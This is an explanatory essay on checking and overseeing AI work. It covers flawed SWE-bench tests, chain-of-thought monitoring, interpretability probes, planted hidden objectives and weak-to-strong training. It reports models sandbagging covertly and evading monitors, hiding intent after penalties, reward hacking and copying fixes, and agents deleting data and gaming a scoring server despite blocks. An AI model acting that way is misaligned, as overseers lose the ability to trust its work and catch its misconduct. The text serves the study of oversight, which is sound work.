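Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case in the statement, a software test covers only the cases somebody wrote down. The test can reject a good program or accept a bad one.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task comes from a problem that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

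Many faulty tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

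OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which means the rate for all 500 is at least 16%.

Models also passed tests for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought showed that it had memorized a parameter that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, which means that its training data included them.

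OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI investigators judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

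Over eight months, the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%.

A test that sometimes accepts bad work also becomes less informative as tasks get harder. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If a model writes a correct program half the time, 95% of the programs that pass are correct. If it writes a correct program only 1% of the time, 17% of those that pass are correct. Letting the model keep trying until something passes doesn't raise that figure.

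### Replication and expert review

A lot of research has neither a formal statement nor a set of tests, so people have to replicate or review the finished work.

Replication can be more or less demanding. Rerunning the biology agent's code on the same data will produce the same 212 genes, because the code will drop the same three samples. An analyst who starts from the raw data might keep those samples and get a different list. A new experiment on other animals would better test what the drug does, but it would cost much more.

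Expert review had an unusually good chance of working in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two AI papers that weren't yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

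The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, fixing nearly every technical problem and producing complete papers. The researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had given up on promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as substantial findings. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

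The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. Rerunning it would have confirmed the numbers without revealing that the experiments couldn't support the conclusions.

Most reviewers know far less about the question than these authors did. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

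AI reviewers might help. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The study is good evidence that reproducible work can be poor research, but weaker evidence about what agents can do in general. It covered two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent.

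### What a correct result can hide

An outcome check covers only what somebody specified. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Nobody could have learned this from the paper. The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. They could learn this only by reading the agents' logs and code, which is a process check.

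SWE-bench Pro had a more widespread problem of this kind. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web instead of working it out, and these fixes also passed the hidden tests. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If all the lost successes were ones it had looked up, the model could have solved about three-quarters of the looked-up tasks on its own.

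Copying a fix is fairly harmless, but checking only the agents' answers would also have missed more serious behavior. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free up disk space and still finished its task, and others have attacked outside systems while working on a test.

### Training on whatever passes

Training on outcome checks rewards anything that passes. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, training under the ideal solution described earlier multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Honest solutions and exploits both get this boost, so training doesn't change the ratio between them.

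| Situation | Honest solutions | Exploits that pass | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, before training | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Ordinary task, after training | 83% | 17% | 0.03% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.1% | 2% | 97.9% |
| Hard task, after training | 5% | 95% | 0.2% |

The model's pass rate on the hard task rises from about 2% to nearly 100%, but almost all of the improvement is fake. Real training can go better or worse than this. The model may never find an exploit, or it may find one that the original model almost never tried.

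The SWE-bench audits found faults in tests that training could exploit, but they did not examine training. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since training on two simple tests made programs harder to judge but barely more correct.

### Can better checks fix this?

A developer could specify more requirements, for example that the biology agent's report list every excluded sample, and use a program to compare that list with the raw data. This would catch the omission in round 14 without anyone reading the transcript. But somebody has to think of each requirement in advance, and extra requirements can also reject good work, as SWE-bench's overly strict tests did.

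Another reply is to keep some tests out of training. If a model's score rises on the training tests but not on the held-out ones, it has probably learned to exploit the training tests. Held-out tests work only while they stay secret, and SWE-bench's tests did not. OpenAI now favours privately written tests and cites GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions as a whole, so this approach again depends on human judgement.

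Developers can also vary the checks they use in training. Suppose a second check initially catches half of the exploits in the ordinary task above, and a caught exploit earns nothing. If it always catches the same half, exploits still make up 9% of the trained model's answers, because training favours the half it misses. If it instead has a random 50% chance of catching each exploit, exploits fall to about 0.1%, because none is always safe to use. A developer could get closer to the random check by drawing different tests from a large pool for each attempt, provided that no exploit passes every test in the pool.

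Finally, developers can limit what an agent can do, as Cursor did when it blocked the project history and the web. They can make the raw data read-only, keep the agent away from outside systems and record every deletion automatically. These limits don't depend on understanding the agent's reasoning, but they get in the way of useful work, since an agent that can't search the web can't look up the literature. They also can't settle cases where the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, biologists often have good reasons to drop a sample. Software can make the agent record the removal, but someone still has to decide whether it was justified.

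## The view that overseers should look inside the model

Software can record that an agent dropped three samples, but not why. The reason matters because an agent that dropped them to get a cleaner result may do something similar where nobody is checking. Some researchers therefore want overseers to examine how a model reached its decision. Overseers can read the model's chain of thought or study the numerical computation underneath, which is called interpretability.

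In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger gives the main argument for looking inside the model. He expects overseeing models' behaviour to get harder as they improve, but sees no equally basic reason why overseeing their thinking should. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but in his view it is "not clearly" better at keeping the pretence out of its own thinking.

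To keep up a pretence, a model has to work out whether anyone is watching, what they want to see and when it can safely do something else. A more able model makes these calculations more accurately, but it still has to make them internally. An overseer who could detect them would have evidence that didn't depend on how convincingly the model behaved.

The argument doesn't establish that anyone can detect these calculations. A more capable model might spread them across more of its network, or do them in a form that researchers can't read. The argument also applies only to pretence. If the biologist's agent dropped the samples because it misunderstood the lab's rules, the analysis is just as wrong, but there is no deceptive thought to find.

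### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

The chain of thought is the easiest place to start, because it is already in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends more research on monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this monitoring, like every other known oversight method, will miss some misbehaviour.

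In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. One is that a language model passes each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, but in the standard design it can get from the top back to the bottom only as written text. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would then have to pass through the text at least 12 times. Real layers can do more than one simple step, but they still have a limit, so models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks.

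Korbak's other reason is that models have had trouble leaving information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

Training can help keep a model's chain of thought informative. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company's approach is to reward only the results and leave the reasoning alone, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of what it writes there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid future pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it.

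Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on OpenAI's o3-mini as it did programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). They found that a monitor with access to the chain of thought could be far better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor even though it was weaker than o3-mini, because o3-mini wrote down what it was doing.

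### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model's bad thoughts in training can teach it to hide its intentions and carry on cheating. A developer who can detect such thoughts may be tempted to do this.

The hard task from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's exploits initially come with a visible statement of intent 95% of the time. The rewards and β are the same as before, except that under the penalty an exploit with visible intent earns nothing. The ideal solution then gives these results:

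| | Honest solutions | Exploits, intent visible | Exploits, intent not visible | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Trained on results only | 4.8% | 90.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained with the penalty | 48.9% | 0.04% | 48.9% | 2.2% |

The penalty cuts cheating from 95% of answers to 49%, but a monitor that used to catch 19 exploits in 20 now catches fewer than one in a thousand. A developer who relied on the monitor would think the cheating had stopped.

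OpenAI tries to avoid this by not supervising the reasoning at all, but Pachocki says this is getting harder. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those. Korbak also lists indirect training pressure among the threats to monitoring, along with direct pressure, reasoning that drifts from readable English, and models that reason in internal numbers instead of text.

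A model may reveal its intentions when it has to write them down to complete a task. Hubinger thinks that when it doesn't have to, it would reveal them reliably only by an accident of training. He would rather train models specifically to report their intentions and knowledge honestly.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published research titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, its newest model had much less trouble controlling its chain of thought.

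OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which users tell a model how to write its reasoning, for instance without certain words. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described a sunlit desk and a mug, and it then answered correctly. A model with this much control could also write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

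Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solved mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems 30.9 minutes long half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems during training.

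To find out what this does to oversight, OpenAI used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The tests measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model did from the evidence available. Some add a hint to a problem, and the monitor must judge whether the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor must work out which of a few possible methods the model used, or whether the model's program exploits a flaw in the grading. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

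Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, though not always for a reassuring reason. In one test, Astra scored higher because it was worse than Sol at hiding confidential figures, not because it was less inclined to hide them.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. On many tests, the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but on two sets it remained. In those, the researchers' change to the task affected Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent reason in its chain of thought. For the biologist, this would be like finding a detailed quality-control argument in round 14 that had nothing to do with why the agent dropped the samples.

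OpenAI also told models to evade monitoring. In one experiment, they had to sandbag, or answer questions badly on purpose, and conceal it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Sabotage was easier to catch when monitors could also see actions, because it usually involves doing something suspicious, while a deliberately poor analysis can look exactly like an honest attempt.

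However, a monitor that could see everything always noticed when the secret task was a mathematics problem that required long reasoning. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning in ordinary text, so its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, disputes this in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He points out that written reasoning can help with misconduct without mentioning it. An agent trying to get a cleaner result could openly calculate how each sample affects the average and omit only its reason for doing so. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor only had to detect irrelevant mathematics and didn't have to judge the motive behind relevant work.

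OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests where it told Astra to evade, and that in its alignment tests Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Mowshowitz replies that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour depends on reading its chain of thought, so that evidence is also weaker now that the chain of thought is harder to monitor.

They also disagree about the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and it doesn't blame changes in the model's design. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose along with its ability to work without written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks greater capability alone can't explain so large a decline. He notes that OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, whereas Astra's control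 increased. He also suspects that recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation without writing, contributed. Astra uses a small amount of it, and OpenAI believes the effect is minimal.

The cause matters because a developer can reverse a decision about design or training. But if greater capability is enough to cause the decline, stronger models from any developer are likely to have the same problem. Pachocki, writing three days after Astra's release, described OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing". He hopes to improve the monitoring and combine it with monitors that directly access the network's internals.

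### Probes, features and steering

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The alternative is to work with activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each fragment of text. Researchers have three basic tools for this.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen thing in the activations. To build one for misleading summaries, a researcher would:

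1. Collect transcripts in which a model knowingly misled the user, along with similar honest ones.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations, a, at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring σ(w · a + b) close to 1 for the misleading transcripts and close to 0 for the honest ones.
4. Apply the same formula to new runs and flag those with high scores.

w · a means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ is the logistic function from the reward model. This takes little enough computation to do at every round of a long run. The first step is difficult because somebody has to know which transcripts are misleading. If the misleading examples are also more formal, the probe may learn to detect formality instead.

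Learned features don't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A second network, often a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each list of activations as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts where its value is highest and label it with what they have in common. This can reveal something nobody had thought to look for, but the label is still a guess, and the approximation leaves out some of what the model computes.

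Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. For example, researchers can pair flattering and honest answers to the same questions, record the activations for each and average the differences to get a direction v. They add some multiple of v to the activations while the model answers a new question. If the average activations were (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for honest ones, v would be (2, 0). Adding half of it to (1.5, 4) would give (2.5, 4). If adding v makes the answers more flattering, the direction influences flattery. A probe alone shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model might not be using.

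### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test these tools by planting a flaw in the model, much as they test human reviewers by planting flaws in the work under review. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games, in which one team gives a model a problem that the team knows about and other people try to find it.

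In their game, the hidden objective was to please reward models. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about AI systems with this objective. According to Hubinger, they then trained it to show some of the habits the documents described, and it picked up the rest without further training. They also trained it to keep the objective secret.

Human research teams took on the challenge first. Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic also built two other auditing agents and tested them on models with planted behaviours.

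| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, working alone | Find the hidden objective | 13% of attempts |
| Many investigators, with findings combined | Find the hidden objective | 42% of attempts |
| Test builder | Write a test that separates models with and without a given behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Broad searcher | Find planted behaviours without knowing what they are | 7 out of 10 |

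Interpretability and training-data search were key to finding the hidden objective. In one case, interpretability tools led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed it. These results only partly support Hubinger's case for looking inside the model, because searching the training data doesn't examine the model's computation. An outside auditor may not have the access that either method requires.

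Single investigators often fixed on an early theory, and combining their findings helped only modestly. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Many investigators together did no better than that, so they probably made similar mistakes or had trouble telling which of their theories was right.

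A clean audit from these agents would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective like this one. If the combined investigators would find it 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. Even the 42% may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. However, these results are from 2025, and newer models may make better auditors.

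### Planted flaws and natural ones

Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally. Planted behaviours could well be easier to find, because deliberately training a model on an objective may leave a clear trace in both the training data and the activations. A natural motive could develop gradually over millions of unrelated tasks, with no single document to find and no single direction in the activations that represents it. But the researchers also trained their model to conceal its objective, which might not happen with a natural flaw.

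Hubinger accepts that planted flaws are a substitute, but he thinks developers will need them more as models improve. When nobody can tell from behaviour whether a model is aligned, a planted flaw is one of the few cases with a known answer. He suggests building models whose flaws only interpretability can detect, and using them to test ways of removing those flaws. He expects that trying a training method on such models first will give the best evidence that it is safe.

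This supports using planted flaws to compare tools more than it supports using them to estimate how many natural flaws an audit would catch. If interpretability helps across many kinds of planted flaw, it has a reasonable chance of helping with natural ones, but the 42% figure may not apply to them. Anthropic's agents also found unplanted behaviour in Claude Opus 4, such as a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But that behaviour was visible in conversation, so it doesn't show that the agents could find a natural motive that a model was hiding.

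### Training a model to answer questions about another

Anthropic's investigator was a general-purpose model with extra tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) instead proposes training a model specifically to understand another one. Transluce published this plan in July 2026. A user would ask the trained model in ordinary language whether, say, the other model sandbags, and the trained model would turn the question into an experiment that a computer can run.

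To test for sandbagging, the program generates 20 tasks of one kind and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether answers to the unlabelled versions score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The assistant's job is to find kinds of task for which they do.

It would learn to do this by predicting the results of many experiments. Transluce estimates that about 10,000 research papers on how machine learning systems work could each supply ten experiments. An AI system would turn each experiment's description into a program, giving 100,000 programs. Running each on about 10,000 inputs would produce a billion examples, or roughly a trillion tokens. A program doesn't have to match the original paper, because the training data records what happened when the program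 ran.

The programs can print their results in any order, so the assistant also learns to reason backwards. It might see that a gap of more than 1.5 points occurred and have to predict the kind of task. Suppose 1% of the tasks in its training data involve safety research, where the gap appears 60% of the time, and it appears by chance in 1% of the others. The assistant should then predict safety research with probability

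(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

If safety research made up 10% of the tasks, the answer would be 87%, although the model under study hadn't changed. Transluce recognises that unnatural inputs could distort the assistant's answers in this way.

Prediction alone may not find rare behaviour, so Transluce would add reinforcement learning. The assistant would propose a range of prompts x and replies y, with probabilities q(x, y), and its reward would be the average of

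log P₀(x) + log P(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λ · J(x, y)

The first term favours natural prompts, the second favours replies that the model under study is likely to give, and the third favours variety. J is a judge's verdict on whether the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets the weight of that verdict. An assistant that found one bizarre prompt with an unlikely reply would score poorly even if the judge decided that the reply showed the behaviour.

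The development plan has several stages. Small models would first learn individual tasks from about 10,000 examples. Larger ones would then train on about 100 tasks, to see whether learning one helps with another. With a million examples or more, the assistant should beat simple baselines on tasks it hasn't trained on. Each stage has criteria for success, so Transluce could find out that the idea isn't working before building the full version.

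The finished assistant would give the user a program, an explanation of how the program captures the question, and inputs that produce the reported result. The user could then run the program herself. One proposed program tests whether a chain of thought determines an answer. For the biologist, the assistant would write up to eight plausible arguments for keeping the three samples. The program would replace the agent's original reasoning with each argument in turn and let the agent continue. If the agent usually dropped the samples anyway, its stated reason probably didn't determine the decision.

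Running a program confirms its output but doesn't show that it answers the right question. For example, the sandbagging program would miss a model that recognises tests without a label. Transluce plans to have people rate whether programs capture what users meant, which again relies on human judgement. Many of the programs also use a language model as a judge, so running them again could repeat that judge's mistakes. If the assistant reports that it found no sandbagging, the user has no example to check. She has to rely on evidence that it would have found sandbagging if there were any, and getting that evidence again requires models with planted flaws.

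## The view that trust can be extended from tasks people can check

People who test tools on planted flaws assume that what works on those flaws will also work on natural ones. Some researchers would base oversight on a larger assumption of the same kind. They propose training models on tasks people can check and relying on generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned in training to cases it hasn't seen. If the biologist can tell good sixty-round analyses from bad ones, training the agent on her verdicts might also improve its 6,000-round analyses, which she can't judge.

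A related proposal leaves the hardest part of the problem to AI systems. People would build an AI researcher whose work they can still read, satisfy themselves that it is trustworthy, and have it work out how to oversee more capable models. The proposal also depends on generalisation, because people can check only some of the researcher's work and must trust the rest.

### Weak-to-strong training

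Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model that outperforms them at everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and it makes mistakes when it labels new examples.
2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
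3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, or the best the student could be expected to do.

The result is a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. The student in this example still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Developers can calculate PGR only on tasks where they already have the correct answers.

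A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in its initial training. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels only need to bring out this existing ability.

Whether that works depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 analyses as sound or unsound and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule fits the labels better than actual soundness, so the student will tend to learn to recognize soundness. But suppose the supervisor's only mistake is to approve unsound analyses with tidy charts. The rule "sound, or has tidy charts" then fits all 1,000 labels, while actual soundness fits only 800, so training pushes the student to copy the mistake.

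Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models. When a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct labels. Changing the training objective raised this figure to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the change as reinforcing the student model's confidence in its own predictions. No method worked consistently in every setting, and results were particularly poor on the reward-model data, the setting closest to RLHF.

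Models may have more difficulty surpassing human supervisors than surpassing small models that supervise them. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human mistakes easy to copy. GPT-4 had no comparable reason to be good at imitating a small model. Its training data also included a great deal of human writing, some of it already at the level the researchers were testing. A model's knowledge of things no person has written about may be harder to bring out.

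*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that researchers have since tried training in repeated rounds and combining several weak supervisors. Much of the theoretical work is about when a student will outperform its supervisor.

### From easier tasks to harder ones

Developers can also train a model on easy tasks with good labels and see how it does on harder ones. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can judge only the lower two. Training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2 gives them evidence about how it would do on level 3. The biologist could train an agent on sixty-round analyses and spend two weeks checking a few 600-round ones. If the quality holds up, she has some reason to trust the agent at 6,000 rounds.

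She would have less reason to trust the longest runs if they involved something new, such as a statistical method she doesn't know. The test fails completely if the agent is scheming, meaning that it is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. A scheming agent could do honest work at 600 rounds because it expects her to check, so she can't infer from its good behaviour there how it will behave on runs it expects nobody to check. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as a condition for relying on this kind of evidence.

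Generalisation can also fail without scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether other models are honest. Since people struggle to judge such experiments, the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The model might learn what makes models honest, or only how those tests usually turn out. If the tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results won't help much.

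To find out which happened, someone has to judge the experiments the model designs, which people couldn't do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues see only two ways around this. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict it, or develop oversight methods good enough to check the harder task. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger also wants researchers to get better at predicting generalisation, partly by studying models with planted flaws, where they can check their predictions.

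### Leike's argument for an AI alignment researcher

People may not have to solve all of this themselves. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, could be extremely difficult, but that people have the easier job of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Its creators could still read such a model's work, since alignment research is their own field. If people can solve the problem, so can a model that is as good at the research as they are.

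Carlsmith similarly argues that building a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence on their own could also build the researcher first. This would probably be faster than working alone, because they could run many copies of the researcher. They could also keep reviewing its work as it comes out and step in when they find a problem. But the argument doesn't show what to do if people can't build even the researcher.

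The claim that experts can judge work in their own field is weaker than it sounds. Carlsmith points out that when researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not have good reason to think this of an AI system, so they have to rely more on the paper to judge whether it is right. Human alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good.

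Leike concedes that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, the kind on which his team has made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason don't improve the results.

He thinks developers can work around this. They can measure some alignment research directly, using PGR or automated audits. For other research, they could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to game. If models have poor research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing), developers could let them try many ideas, then keep the interesting results and ask for many replications. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time.

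Much can still depend on fuzzy judgements, since a bad choice of question can waste months of good engineering. Somebody also has to decide which results are interesting and whether the rubric rewards the right thing.

### Nine AI researchers and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports a test of how well AI systems can do the measurable part of this work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. Each had its own workspace and a different but vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. The copies shared findings on a forum and could submit any method to a server that returned its PGR.

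The weak supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had a large advantage in time, working 800 hours between them, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked 112. They could also submit as many methods as they liked for scoring, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, at least twice the human result. The next best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse.

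The technical account, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explains several of the agents' methods. One of them estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A to reply B and picks the better reply 70% of the time, but the strong model's own first impression gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The two combine by Bayes' rule:

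P(A is better) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

The student then trains on 37% instead of on the supervisor's verdict. The full method, which also estimates how the supervisor's reliability varies from case to case, reached a PGR of 0.78.

Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of half a point wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one and call it one of the best. The gain was small because the strong model's first impressions on production data were too weak to correct the labels. If that first impression is 50%, the formula returns 70%, and the student can rely only on the supervisor. The researchers suspect that they asked for those impressions in too simple a way. They tested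 only one method, so the result is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but it fits a pattern in which the agents exploited peculiarities of the models and data they were working with.

The agents also tried to game the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the scoring server returned a higher score.

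Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents got around several attempts to block them. The separate test questions didn't expose some of the tricks, which worked there too, even though the mathematics questions came from a different source and the programming questions were harder. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

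Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, and doesn't claim the agents are general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train AI researchers on fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. So far, the method that would extend trust to fuzzy tasks has produced its large gains only on tasks with definite answers.

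### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic released a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a way to train the model, and spent about 30 minutes training it. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

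For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

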